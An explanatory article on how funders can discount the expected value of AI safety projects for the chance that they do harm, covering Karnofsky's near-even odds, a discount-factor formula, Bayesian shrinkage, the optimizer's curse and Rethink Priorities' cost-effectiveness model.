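# Discounting the expected value of AI safety projects for the chance that they do harm

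## How a chance of doing harm enters an expected-value estimate

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing catastrophes, whether through loss of human control or through misuse. Funders in the field often compare projects by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An estimate that includes only success and failure leaves out the chance that a project does harm. For example, a safety project can speed up the technology its backers hoped to restrain, or turn a government against AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks harm is almost as likely as benefit. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens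 of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the odds of such work being good at "worse than 51/49", meaning that benefit is still likelier than harm but the odds are even closer than 51 to 49. He expects the odds to approach "50+ε%", or just above even, as people learn more.

Karnofsky made the remark in answer to the host, Rob Wiblin, who asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a safety project would help. Karnofsky had in mind people who hope to improve the future over billions of years. His example was alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A promising technique may draw researchers away from another approach that would have worked, or lead developers to believe too early that they have solved the problem. Wiblin thought 60/40 odds were fair for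 some technical and security work if one considers only the next 20 to 50 years, though he added that most of the work will probably make no difference. Karnofsky more or less agreed about the shorter span. Both sets of odds are personal judgements, and neither man supported them with a count of past projects.

Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) lists the routes to harm that he takes seriously. Bad regulation can make things worse, and governance work can raise the risk of conflict between great powers, concentrate power in a few hands or spread it to people who misuse it. Activists can polarise the public against their own cause. Weak technical work can create a false sense of security, and good technical work can accelerate AI progress, as can the money, talent and attention that safety advocates bring to the field. Schmied notes that AI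 safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other entries depend on harder questions, such as whether a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI, whether trying to control AI systems will make them adversarial, and whether those systems will have welfare that such control would harm. Schmied tentatively puts his confidence that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%". This estimate is for the field as a whole, so the odds for an individual project may differ.

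### Sign error and what a project is compared with

A funder makes a *sign error* when she judges a project's total value to be positive but it is actually negative, meaning the project does harm on balance. She cannot tell which it is from the direct effect alone. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees someone in charge and doesn't call, so the patient may end up with worse care than if the student had kept away.

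The estimate compares the world with the project to the world in which nobody carries it out, not to the world as it was before. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision as harming a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a project means replacing the single person with everyone the project affects, over whatever period the funder cares about. Karnofsky and Wiblin arrived at different odds partly because they had different periods in mind.

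"Not doing the project" leaves open what would happen to the money and staff. 80,000 Hours treats the diversion of resources as a form of harm, since a project that does some good may absorb funds that would have done more elsewhere. The arithmetic is simpler if the funder first estimates the project's effect on the world, then compares it with the next-best use of her money. Including the lost alternative in both steps would count it twice. Crowding out belongs in the first step, because the project itself causes the loss when its announcement discourages a more capable team from starting.

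### The discount factor

Among comparable projects that have any effect, let q, the *base rate of sign error*, be the share that turn out harmful on balance. If 97 of 100 projects change nothing, two help and one harms, q is one third. It is easy to count all 100 projects by mistake and get 1%. The 97 projects with no effect bring the group's average value closer to zero, but they cannot change whether it is positive or negative.

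Let G be the average benefit when a project helps and L the average harm when it harms, both as positive numbers. A project that has an effect is then worth, in expectation,

(1 − q)G − qL.

The *loss ratio*, r = L/G, expresses the harm as a multiple of the benefit. Putting rG in place of L gives

G × [1 − q(1 + r)].

The expression in square brackets is the *discount factor*, by which the benefit of a helpful outcome is multiplied to allow for sign error. It reaches zero at the break-even point, q = 1/(1 + r). If q is higher than that, the project does more harm than good in expectation. Multiplying the result by the probability of having any effect accounts for projects that have no effect.

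The term 1 + r is needed because harm reduces expected value more than failure does. Moving a percentage point of probability from "helps" to "does nothing" lowers the expected value by a hundredth of G. Moving it from "helps" to "harms" lowers it by a hundredth of G plus a hundredth of L. So a 30% chance of failure leaves 0.7 of the benefit, while a 30% chance of harm as large as the benefit leaves 0.4.

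The discount should be applied only to G, the estimate that leaves out possible harm. A forecast that averages over good and bad outcomes already includes the harm, so discounting it would count the harm twice. The discount also doesn't correct a G that is too optimistic. Correcting that requires shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of its reference class. Karnofsky has proposed shrinkage for estimates of what charities achieve.

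| q | Factor if r = 0.5 | Factor if r = 1 | Factor if r = 2 | Loss ratio at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.5 |
| 49% | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 1.04 |

The r = 1 column shows the *symmetric error model*, in which harms are on average as large as benefits. Its 30% row matches the default chance of harm in a model of an AI misalignment project by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. With a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm, a project keeps a fiftieth of its value. With Wiblin's 60/40 split it keeps a fifth, which is ten times as much, although the two men's estimates differ by only nine percentage points.

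The factor is also very sensitive to q near even odds. Lowering q from 49% to 48% doubles the factor to 0.04, whereas lowering it from 10% to 9% raises the factor only from 0.80 to 0.82. At 51% the factor is negative. Nobody knows q for AI safety work to within a point or two, so someone who takes Karnofsky's odds literally has little reason to be confident about whether a given project's expected value is positive or negative. Anthony DiGiovanni, who gathered passages from this interview and others in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to determine the sign "without making an arbitrary call".

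### When harms and benefits differ in size

An *asymmetric error model* is one in which harms and benefits differ in average size or arise by different mechanisms. If harms are twice as large as benefits, the break-even chance of harm falls from 50% to 33%, so a project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm has negative expected value. A 51/49 project has negative expected value once harms exceed benefits by more than about 4%. If harms are half as large as benefits, the same project has an expected value of more than a quarter of G. Karnofsky's remark concerns only probability, and at those odds the expected value depends almost entirely on r, the ratio of harm to benefit, for which he gave no figure.

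One can fairly argue for starting near r = 1 because, as 80,000 Hours points out, the features that let a project do a great deal of good also let it do damage. The more important the problem, the worse it is to set it back, and the more neglected the field, the more one actor can change its direction. But this is a rough default, and r varies by project. It is close to zero for writing a novel that no publisher wants, which only wastes some of the writer's time. In what 80,000 Hours calls fragile fields, the potential for harm can equal or exceed the potential for good.

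A project that will probably do net harm can still have a positive expected value if the harm is small and the possible benefit large. Suppose a research project has a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 units, but also speeds up AI development, which does 5 units of harm whether or not the breakthrough comes. Its expected value is 20 − 5 = 15 units, even though q, the probability of net harm, is 80%. The net harm without a breakthrough is 5 units and the net benefit with one is 95, so the loss ratio r is about 0.05, and the project would break even only at a q of 95%.

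The opposite case is harder to notice. L is an average, so a single disaster can account for most of it. Suppose q is 10%, and of every ten harmful projects, nine do half as much harm as a typical success does good (0.5G) and the tenth does 100 times as much (100G). The average harm is then about 10.5G, which is above the break-even level of 9G, so the projects as a group have negative expected value. Yet a funder who looked at 50 such projects would, more likely than not, see no disaster among them.

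### Rankings and other uses of the money

If the same discount applies to every AI safety project, it leaves their order as it was. Say that project A would bring 100 units of benefit per million dollars if it helped and project B 60, and that both have the same chance of having an effect. With q at 30% and r at 1, they are worth 40 and 24. A still beats B by the same proportion. A funder whose budget can only go to AI safety learns nothing from the exercise about which project to pick. (If the common factor is negative, she learns that she should fund neither.)

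She does learn something if she could spend the money elsewhere. An alternative worth a reliable 30 units ranks below both projects before the discount and between them after it. GiveWell (2026) uses an outside benchmark of this kind, comparing the value of every programme it evaluates with that of giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries. At 51/49 and r = 1, an AI safety project would match such a benchmark only if its helpful outcome, after allowing for the chance of no effect, were worth fifty times as much per dollar.

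The discount for possible harm can be large, but a cause with high enough stakes can still come out ahead. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI is still probably the most important thing to work on, but not "by orders and orders of magnitude", because it is so uncertain whether the work helps or harms. For example, a cause that looks a thousand times better than its rival is still twenty times better after its value is divided by fifty, if the rival needs no discount.

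Karnofsky observed that malaria nets, like AI safety projects, come very close to 50/50 between doing good and doing harm if they are judged by their effects on all future generations. If the estimates for both causes are multiplied by 0.02 for this reason, the comparison between them doesn't change. A funder who counts an AI project's possible harms a million years from now, but counts only the children that nets save this decade, is measuring the two over different time spans.

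Wiblin also argued that doubling every part of the field at once would surely have better than 51% odds of improving matters. Karnofsky agreed, reasoning that noise falls as the sample grows. Suppose that each project independently does one unit of good with probability 51% and one unit of harm otherwise. The chance that the total is positive is about 84% with 2,500 projects and about 98% with 10,000, but each project's expected value is still only 0.02 units. Spreading money over many projects makes a good total more likely without raising the expected value of a dollar. It also does so only to the extent that the projects' errors are independent. If the whole field is wrong about what a good outcome would be, which Karnofsky considers possible, 10,000 projects can share the same mistake.

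Within AI safety, the discount can change the ranking of projects if q or r differs between them, and there are reasons to expect such differences. 80,000 Hours considers global health a relatively safe area and policy on transformative AI perhaps the riskiest it recommends. It expects unintended harm to be more common in fields with poor feedback, no expert consensus, sensitive information or organised opponents, and in fields where things are already going unexpectedly well, because a random shock is then more likely to hurt. AI projects have these traits to different degrees. If A is a lobbying campaign with a q of 40% and B is a security engineering project with a q of 10%, then with r at 1 their values change from 40 and 24 to 20 and 48, and B ranks first.

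## Holden Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment of charity estimates

Karnofsky argued for shrinking charity estimates in a 2011 GiveWell blog post, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. He objected to donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, because they gave a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. By the donors' method, she should leave the child and fund the research.

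Karnofsky's alternative starts from a prior, which is a view of how valuable such projects usually are, formed before looking at the estimate. The more reliable the estimate, the more it changes that view. He took an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the overall average, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. This adjustment toward the average is called shrinkage, and it is larger for the beer with fewer reviews. Karnofsky admitted that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten. He believed that it had once used a higher number and that lowering the number had changed the rankings dramatically.

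### The formula

A charity estimate doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another measure of reliability. He asked Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for a model with two assumptions. The true values of projects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. (The standard deviation measures spread: about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Each estimate x equals the project's true value plus an error, which also follows a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation e. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the estimate into a new bell curve, the posterior, with

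posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²).

The posterior mean is an average of m and x, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

In Karnofsky's main case, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight and the posterior mean is 5. The posterior mean falls to 2 if the error's standard deviation is 2, and to about 0.1, a fiftieth of the first figure, if it is 10.

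An error as large as the estimate is his model of a back-of-the-envelope calculation, whose right answer could easily be zero or twice the stated figure. Setting both x and e to X gives a posterior mean of

X / (X² + 1).

The adjusted estimate reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1 and then falls towards zero. The claimed value grows in proportion to X, but the weight given to it falls roughly as 1/X² when X is large, so raising the claim above X = 1 makes a project look worse.

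Karnofsky used this result against Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets the money. If the stranger claims that paying him is worth X units, a cautious person might assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. She would still value paying at 0.0001X, which is 100 units if X is a million, and the stranger can always name a bigger number. Under Karnofsky's formula, a claim of a million units is worth about a millionth of a unit. He therefore objected to multiplying estimates by ad hoc figures such as 10% or 20%, because the right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is, how firm the prior is and how far apart the two are.

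Better evidence reduces the shrinkage. In a follow-up post, *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness Via Critical Inquiry*, Karnofsky considered k independent, equally rough estimates that all equal X. The posterior mean is then kX/(X² + k), which can be at most half the square root of k. The maximum with four estimates is therefore 1, twice the maximum with one. However, he thought that formal estimates of the same charity were rarely independent, because they tend to use the same background data and make the same simplifications. He preferred to check a charity's story from different angles.

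### Base rates as priors

Karnofsky set zero at the value of an average charity, so a negative number in his model means below average, not necessarily harmful. To apply the model to sign error, we have to redefine zero as no effect. The base rate of sign error, q, is then the share of the prior's bell curve that lies below zero. The curve assigns zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, which is consistent with q because q excludes projects that change nothing.

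A prior centred on zero corresponds to a 50% base rate of harm. It shrinks a positive estimate but can never make it negative, because the posterior mean is a positive fraction of the estimate. The chance of harm may still be large. For example, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 leaves a 46% chance that the project does harm, only slightly below the base rate.

A prior with a negative mean can turn a positive estimate negative. Suppose the prior has mean m and a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates a project's value at 2, with a standard error of 2. The adjusted estimate is 0.8m + 0.4, which is negative when m is below −0.5. The base rate determines m.

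| Base rate of sign error | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Chance of harm after the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 60% | −0.25 | 0.20 | 41% |
| 69% | −0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | −0.84 | −0.27 | 62% |

A moderately favourable estimate is therefore enough to justify this project even if most comparable projects do harm, as long as the base rate of harm is below about 69%. The base rate is the probability of harm before anyone has evaluated the project, and the estimate is further evidence. A funder who has already included q in the prior in this way should not also multiply by the discount factor.

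The 69% threshold depends heavily on the other inputs. With an error of 1 instead of 2, the base rate would have to exceed 98% before the posterior mean turned negative, but with an error of 4 it would need to exceed only 55%. The threshold also depends on the spread of true values, falling to 60% if their standard deviation is 0.5 and rising to 84% if it is 2. To decide, the funder therefore needs to know how often projects backfire, how much they differ from one another, and how accurate her analysts' estimates are.

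The bell curve is also a restrictive assumption. Fixing q fixes the loss ratio r, at about 0.62 for a base rate of 30% and 1.26 for 60%. Because a bell curve is symmetric about its mean, expected value turns negative exactly when harm becomes more likely than benefit. The research project with an 80% chance of a small harm and a 20% chance of a breakthrough, which has positive expected value, does not fit this model.

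The formula also does not correct for bias. It assumes that the analyst's errors average out to zero, which is doubtful if she has listed a project's benefits and forgotten its side effects. If analysts typically overlook one unit of harm, an estimate of 2 should be entered as 1. The posterior mean is then very close to zero at a base rate of 60%.

### Extreme priors and double counting

Karnofsky also posted his argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that the prior and the estimate in the main case could not both be right. A true value near 10 is practically impossible if the prior is right, and a true value near 0 is practically impossible if the estimate has an error of only 1. He argued that someone in this position should conclude that an assumption is wrong rather than settle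 on 5, which is five standard deviations from both 0 and 10.

Steven Kaas (2013) developed the objection at length in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a post funded by MIRI, which works on risks from advanced AI. He defended charities that try to reduce existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. In Karnofsky's prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Kaas argued that only priors nearly this extreme could make such charities a bad use of money, and that nothing in our experience justifies them. For example, one estimate he cited put the cost of saving a present-day life through AI risk research at about ten cents, compared with $1,000 through international aid. Given these figures, a donor should prefer aid only if the chance that the estimate is correct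 is below one in 10,000. Kaas guessed that the estimate was too optimistic, but not by that much.

Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed to a case where a bell-curve prior had already failed. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, yet such a prior gives a charity only a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Kaas instead tried a power law, which makes very high values rare, but much less rare than a bell curve does. In his example, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. He thought evidence could overcome odds of a million to one, since most of the million charities are obviously not trying to be that effective.

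Kaas's other main objection was that the adjustment could count the prior twice. A careful analyst will already have lowered an estimate that looks too good to be true, so a funder who treats it as raw evidence and shrinks it again overcorrects. In the 60% row of the table, for example, the right answer is 0.20. If the analyst has already made the adjustment and reports 0.20, the funder may not realise this and may enter it into the formula as a new estimate with an error of 2. She then gets −0.16 and turns down a project she should have funded. If the prior were centred on zero, double counting would make the value too small but leave it positive.

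Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had never advocated counting the same reasons for scepticism twice. Some doubts, such as a field's low replication rate, belong explicitly in the calculation, and others in the prior. This is a fair defence, but it only works if the funder knows which doubts the analyst has already included.

Karnofsky also denied that he had ruled out existential risk charities. He agreed with the title of Kaas's post, and said that his argument defeated only the case for charities that relied on a tiny chance of a vast benefit. He explained that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, and that ordinary aid may also have long-lasting effects. He had also tried a log-normal model, in which the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, and found that the results did not change much. He argued that even an extremely low prior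 probability can be easy to overturn. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it, the listener immediately believes that it was the number picked, despite having been almost certain beforehand that it would not be.

The example works because people rarely misreport a number they have just read. A rough calculation of a charity's value is much less reliable, so it cannot overcome a very low prior probability in the same way. Kaas seems right that a bell curve poorly describes how much charities differ at the top. But neither correction helps a funder decide what to do about harmful projects, and the log-normal prior makes that decision harder. It allows for enormously effective charities, but a log-normal quantity is always positive, so the prior excludes charities that do harm.

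### Multiplying a sign by a scale

Kaas had limited his argument to charities that mostly do good. One commenter objected that people create the risk from AI, so giving some of them money can increase it. A funder who adds up only the benefits that an organisation claims for itself cannot tell whether its net effect is positive. Kaas accepted that he had not addressed this and passed on a suggestion from Shulman, which was to model a charity's impact as the product of two uncertain quantities. The first represents whether the charity mostly helps or harms, and follows a bell curve centred on zero or with much of its area below zero. The second is the size of the charity's effects, which is always positive and has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not negligibly rare.

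Call these the sign variable S and the scale variable Z. The project's value is V = S × Z, and if S and Z are independent, the expected value is

E[V] = E[S] × E[Z],

where E stands for the average. Z is positive, so E[V] has the same sign as E[S]. However large the stakes are, they cannot rescue a project whose average sign is negative. In fact they make it worse.

A simplified version of Shulman's suggestion recovers the discount factor. Let S be 1 when the project helps and −r when it harms. If q is the chance of harm, the average of S is (1 − q) − qr, or 1 − q(1 + r), and the average of the scale Z replaces G, the average benefit of a helpful project. Suppose that Z is usually 1 but has a 1% chance of being 10,000, which gives an average of about 101. With r at 1, the expected value is about 2 units if q is 49% and about −2 units if q is 51%. If the rare outcome matters a thousand times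 more than that, the values become roughly 2,000 and −2,000, but the decision stays the same in each case.

People often argue for a project by describing how much is at stake. Evidence that AI could determine humanity's long-term future is evidence about Z. It makes AI projects more important, along with finding out whether they help or do harm, but it gives no reason to think that any of them will help. Evidence about S has to come from elsewhere, such as how similar campaigns turned out or an account of how the project is supposed to work. Shrinkage can then be applied to S alone. If the prior for S has the −0.25 mean from the table's 60% row, and the evidence puts S at 2 with an error of 2, the new average of S is 0.20, so the project is worth 0.20 times the average scale.

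Independence is a strong assumption because sign and scale may be correlated, as they could be in a model like the one Rethink Priorities built for an AI misalignment project. The formula also requires Z to have a finite average. Kaas discussed priors whose tails are so heavy that the average is infinite, and Karnofsky rejected such priors because of their strange implications. If the sign is also uncertain, the expected benefit and expected harm are both infinite, and the difference between them is undefined. A funder who holds such a prior cannot say whether the project is good or bad in expectation, even if she is 99% sure that it will help.

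### The optimizer's curse

In practice, a funder compares many projects and picks the one that looks best, which creates a further error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker can expect to be disappointed by that amount. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook calculation in which the expected disappointment with 30 options is about 2.

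The problem shrinks when some options really are better than others, because true value and not just luck then affects which option looks best. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation was faulty. Their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they lie two units apart. In the two-unit case, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average.

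The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a related analysis with two colleagues in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse is excessive optimism, not bad decisions. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it may not be if some are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it held. One label was exact and read 50. The other nine were very noisy, and the highest of them read 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who trusted the labels and chose the box marked 60 would have got five fewer coins than the box marked 50 held.

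The curse can also produce sign errors. Suppose that a funder looks at 30 projects that each do half a unit of harm, and that her estimates have errors of 1. The best-looking project will have an average estimate of about +1.5. She funds it in good faith, without any bias in her methods, and does harm. Had she considered only three such projects, the winner's average estimate would have been about +0.35. A larger search has made a harmful project look better. (Selection of this kind can also happen across several funders, if any one of them is able to pay for the project.)

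Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser quotes, is to shrink every estimate towards a prior and then rank the projects by their posterior means. An unbiased estimate averages out to the truth over many estimates of the same project, but the funder has only one set of estimates and picks the project that looks best. A posterior mean is the average true value of projects with estimates like the ones she has seen, so it already allows for errors that make a project look better than it is, and picking the highest one adds no bias.

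That holds only if the prior is correct. Suppose that true values average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, that errors have a standard deviation of 2, and that the funder wrongly centres her prior on zero. She compares three projects and shrinks their estimates with the formula. The project with the highest estimate will have a posterior mean of about +0.28 on average, but a true value of about −0.12. Shrinkage removes most of the exaggeration, but the sign is still wrong. Her mistake about the prior mean adds 0.4 to every project's posterior mean, so she can't detect it from the ranking, which stays the same.

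Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, doubts that funders can find the right prior. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that the adjustment may work well for an organisation with many records of its forecasts and results. But most philanthropists have no such records, and many of the causes they consider are new. He also rejects Karnofsky's suggestion that intuition can supply the prior. He argues that someone who had a prior in mind could draw it and do the calculation, yet Karnofsky says that a formal calculation is rarely reasonable. Christian Smith thinks that using intuition in this way is ordinary critical judgement, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. He recommends checking a project against several models and funding work with observable results.

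His criticism is especially strong for AI safety, where nobody has measured how much good or harm most past projects did. But using estimates unadjusted amounts to assuming either that they have no error or that a project is equally likely to have any value at all, and both assumptions are less plausible than a rough prior. A funder can try several priors and see whether the decision changes. In the table above, a funder unsure whether q is 30% or 60% would fund the project either way, but one who thought it might be 80% would have to investigate further.

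Learning the prior from the estimates themselves would reduce the reliance on judgement. Gelman recommends hierarchical Bayesian methods, which use a whole group of estimates to infer how much of their variation is likely to be real. The textbook version assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true value behind it. Chen (2022) notes that data often contradict this assumption, and that making it when it is false can lead to worse decisions. The assumption could easily fail in AI safety. Political campaigns may be both harder to evaluate than engineering projects and more likely to backfire, in which case shrinking both towards a common average would make the campaigns look better than they are.

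Pooling estimates cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. If 30 analysts each forget that their project will speed up AI development, the average of their estimates will still be too high, and a prior learned from those estimates will be centred too high. To find q, someone has to check what projects actually did.

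## Rethink Priorities' model of an AI misalignment project

Without a record of what past projects did, anyone who models an AI safety project has to choose q by judgement. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a tool in which users make this choice. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life that $1,000 buys. Users enter a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 150,000 random values from each range and calculating a result for each set of draws.

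For a project meant to reduce existential risk, each simulation also randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. The project usually makes no difference, because no catastrophe happens in the coming decades or because one happens anyway. In a few simulations it prevents human extinction, and the years of life that follow are counted as a benefit. In others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and the years of life lost are counted as a harm. By default the model counts only the first 1,000 years, but users can extend this to include a future in which humanity settles other star systems.

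The software could have allowed for a 30% chance of failure more simply, by cutting every result by 30%. The average would have been the same, but every simulation would have looked like a modest success, and a funder who dislikes risk could not have seen how often her money would achieve nothing or do harm.

### The default settings

The default AI misalignment "megaproject" costs at least $8 billion and has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 30% chance of raising it. A project that backfires raises the risk 0.3 times as much as a successful one lowers it. The base rate of sign error, q, and the loss ratio, r, are therefore both 0.3.

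| Outcome | Chance | Value (full benefit = 1) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the risk | 1.89% | 1 | 0.0189 |
| Raises the risk | 0.81% | −0.3 | −0.0024 |

If the project has an effect, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61 of the full benefit. That would fall to 0.40 if harms were as large as benefits, and to zero if harms were 2.33 times as large. Including the 97.3% chance of no effect, the project's expected value is about 0.016 of the full benefit.

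Some readers thought the defaults too pessimistic. One objected that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that alignment may be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough to solve without the money, and that getting companies to adopt a solution would also be difficult. The team member conceded that the project could also plausibly have a higher chance of having an impact but a lower chance of that impact being good, since a few billion dollars is "likely to shake things up".

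That change would matter a great deal. Suppose a more disruptive project has a 10% chance of having an effect and a 60% chance that the effect is good. With r at 0.3, it is worth 0.048, three times as much as the default project. With r at 2, it is worth −0.02, while the default project is worth 0.003. The team could not agree on the defaults and told readers to put very little trust in them, so the choice of r needs a separate argument.

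### How large a harm to expect

A loss ratio of 0.3 makes sense if people notice and correct most harms. If harms and benefits start out equally large, and companies and governments undo 70% of the harm before it can contribute to a catastrophe, the ratio is 0.3. This assumption could fit a flawed safety test whose failure comes to light in a minor accident, but it fits poorly when a project gives developers false confidence, because the harm is that they don't notice a problem. Benefits can also fade. If half of the benefit disappears along with 70% of the harm, the ratio is 0.6.

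There is also a reason to expect a ratio above 1, which is that a low risk has more room to rise than to fall. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a project can lower it by at most 10 percentage points, but could in principle raise it by 90. Those extremes give a loss ratio of 9. Hardly any project could remove the whole risk or make catastrophe certain, however, so it is fairer to compare a project that divides the odds of catastrophe by some factor k with one that multiplies them by k. If the odds start at o, which is 1/9 for a 10% risk, the loss ratio is

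r = (k + o) / (1 + ko).

| Change in the odds | Risk if the project helps | Risk if it harms | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (k = 1.01) | 9.91% | 10.09% | 1.01 |
| Twofold (k = 2) | 5.3% | 18.2% | 1.73 |
| Tenfold (k = 10) | 1.1% | 52.6% | 4.79 |

So for small changes, the extra room hardly matters. Rethink Priorities thought it implausible that even a billion-dollar project would remove a significant part of the risk, which suggests a ratio close to 1. But a few large effects can raise the average. If, of every 100 projects that have an effect, 99 change the odds by 1% and one changes them tenfold, the average harm is 2.9 times the average benefit. If q is 30%, those projects have negative expected value as a group.

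The argument also depends on the starting risk. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely, a twofold change in the odds gives a loss ratio of 0.58, because a risk that high has more room to fall than to rise.

In a companion report on existential risk work, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities modelled twelve hypothetical projects. She gave each a 10% or 45% chance of backfiring if it had any effect, and assumed that the harm would be between 10% and 100% as large as the benefit. Even with a 45% chance of backfiring, a project has a negative expected value only if its loss ratio (the harm divided by the benefit) is above 1.22, so none of the twelve could have had one. Duffy lists the limit on harm among the assumptions that favour existential risk work. For an ordinary project that changes the risk slightly, a ratio near 1 seems easier to defend than 0.3, unless there is a specific reason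 to think that someone will catch the harm.

### Why 150,000 simulations were not enough

When the team allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 simulations was positive in some runs and negative in others. The average became stable only with billions of simulations.

With the default settings, the project has no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations, so the average depends on fewer than 600 of them. The effects in those simulations also vary enormously in size. The value of preventing extinction depends mainly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. Settlement expands in every direction, so doubling its speed multiplies the settled volume by eight. A handful of simulations with long and rapid expansion can therefore outweigh all the others.

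With the default settings, the project causes 9 extinctions for every 70 it prevents. If a single simulation outweighs all the rest, there is therefore about an 11% chance that it is a harmful one and that the average is negative. Running more simulations reduces the problem slowly, because sampling error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as many simulations, or 1.5 billion.

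The swings are a computing problem and don't suggest that the project's expected value is close to zero. If the inputs are independent, a user can check its sign by hand from q and r. A reader asked why the team had not calculated the averages directly. The team answered that simulation is slower but still works when a model becomes too complicated for direct calculation. Rethink Priorities did conclude from the swings that nobody can predict much about the value any single project will actually produce.

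### When backfire and scale go together

The software draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warned that existential risk work might have a hugely negative expected value if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity settles space quickly. In the notation of the sign variable S and the scale variable Z,

E[V] = E[S] × E[Z] + Cov(S, Z),

where the last term, the covariance, is negative if projects tend to do harm when the stakes are high.

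Suppose there is a 90% chance of slow settlement, in which preventing extinction is worth 1 unit, and a 10% chance of fast settlement, in which it is worth 1,000. On average, preventing extinction is then worth 100.9 units. In every row of this table, the project's overall chance of backfiring, if it has any effect, is 30%.

| Backfire if settlement is slow | Backfire if settlement is fast | Value if r = 0.3 | Value if r = 1 |
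|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10% | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 61.5 | 40.4 |
| 27% | 60% | 22.6 | −19.6 |
| 23% | 90% | −16.4 | −79.5 |

Fast settlement accounts for almost all of the value, so the result depends almost entirely on the chance of backfire in that future. If r is 0.3, the project does harm in expectation only if this chance exceeds about 77%. If r is 1, slightly more than 50% is enough. An analyst who knew only that 30% of projects backfire could not tell which row applies. Running billions of simulations with independent draws would only give her a more precise estimate of the second row.

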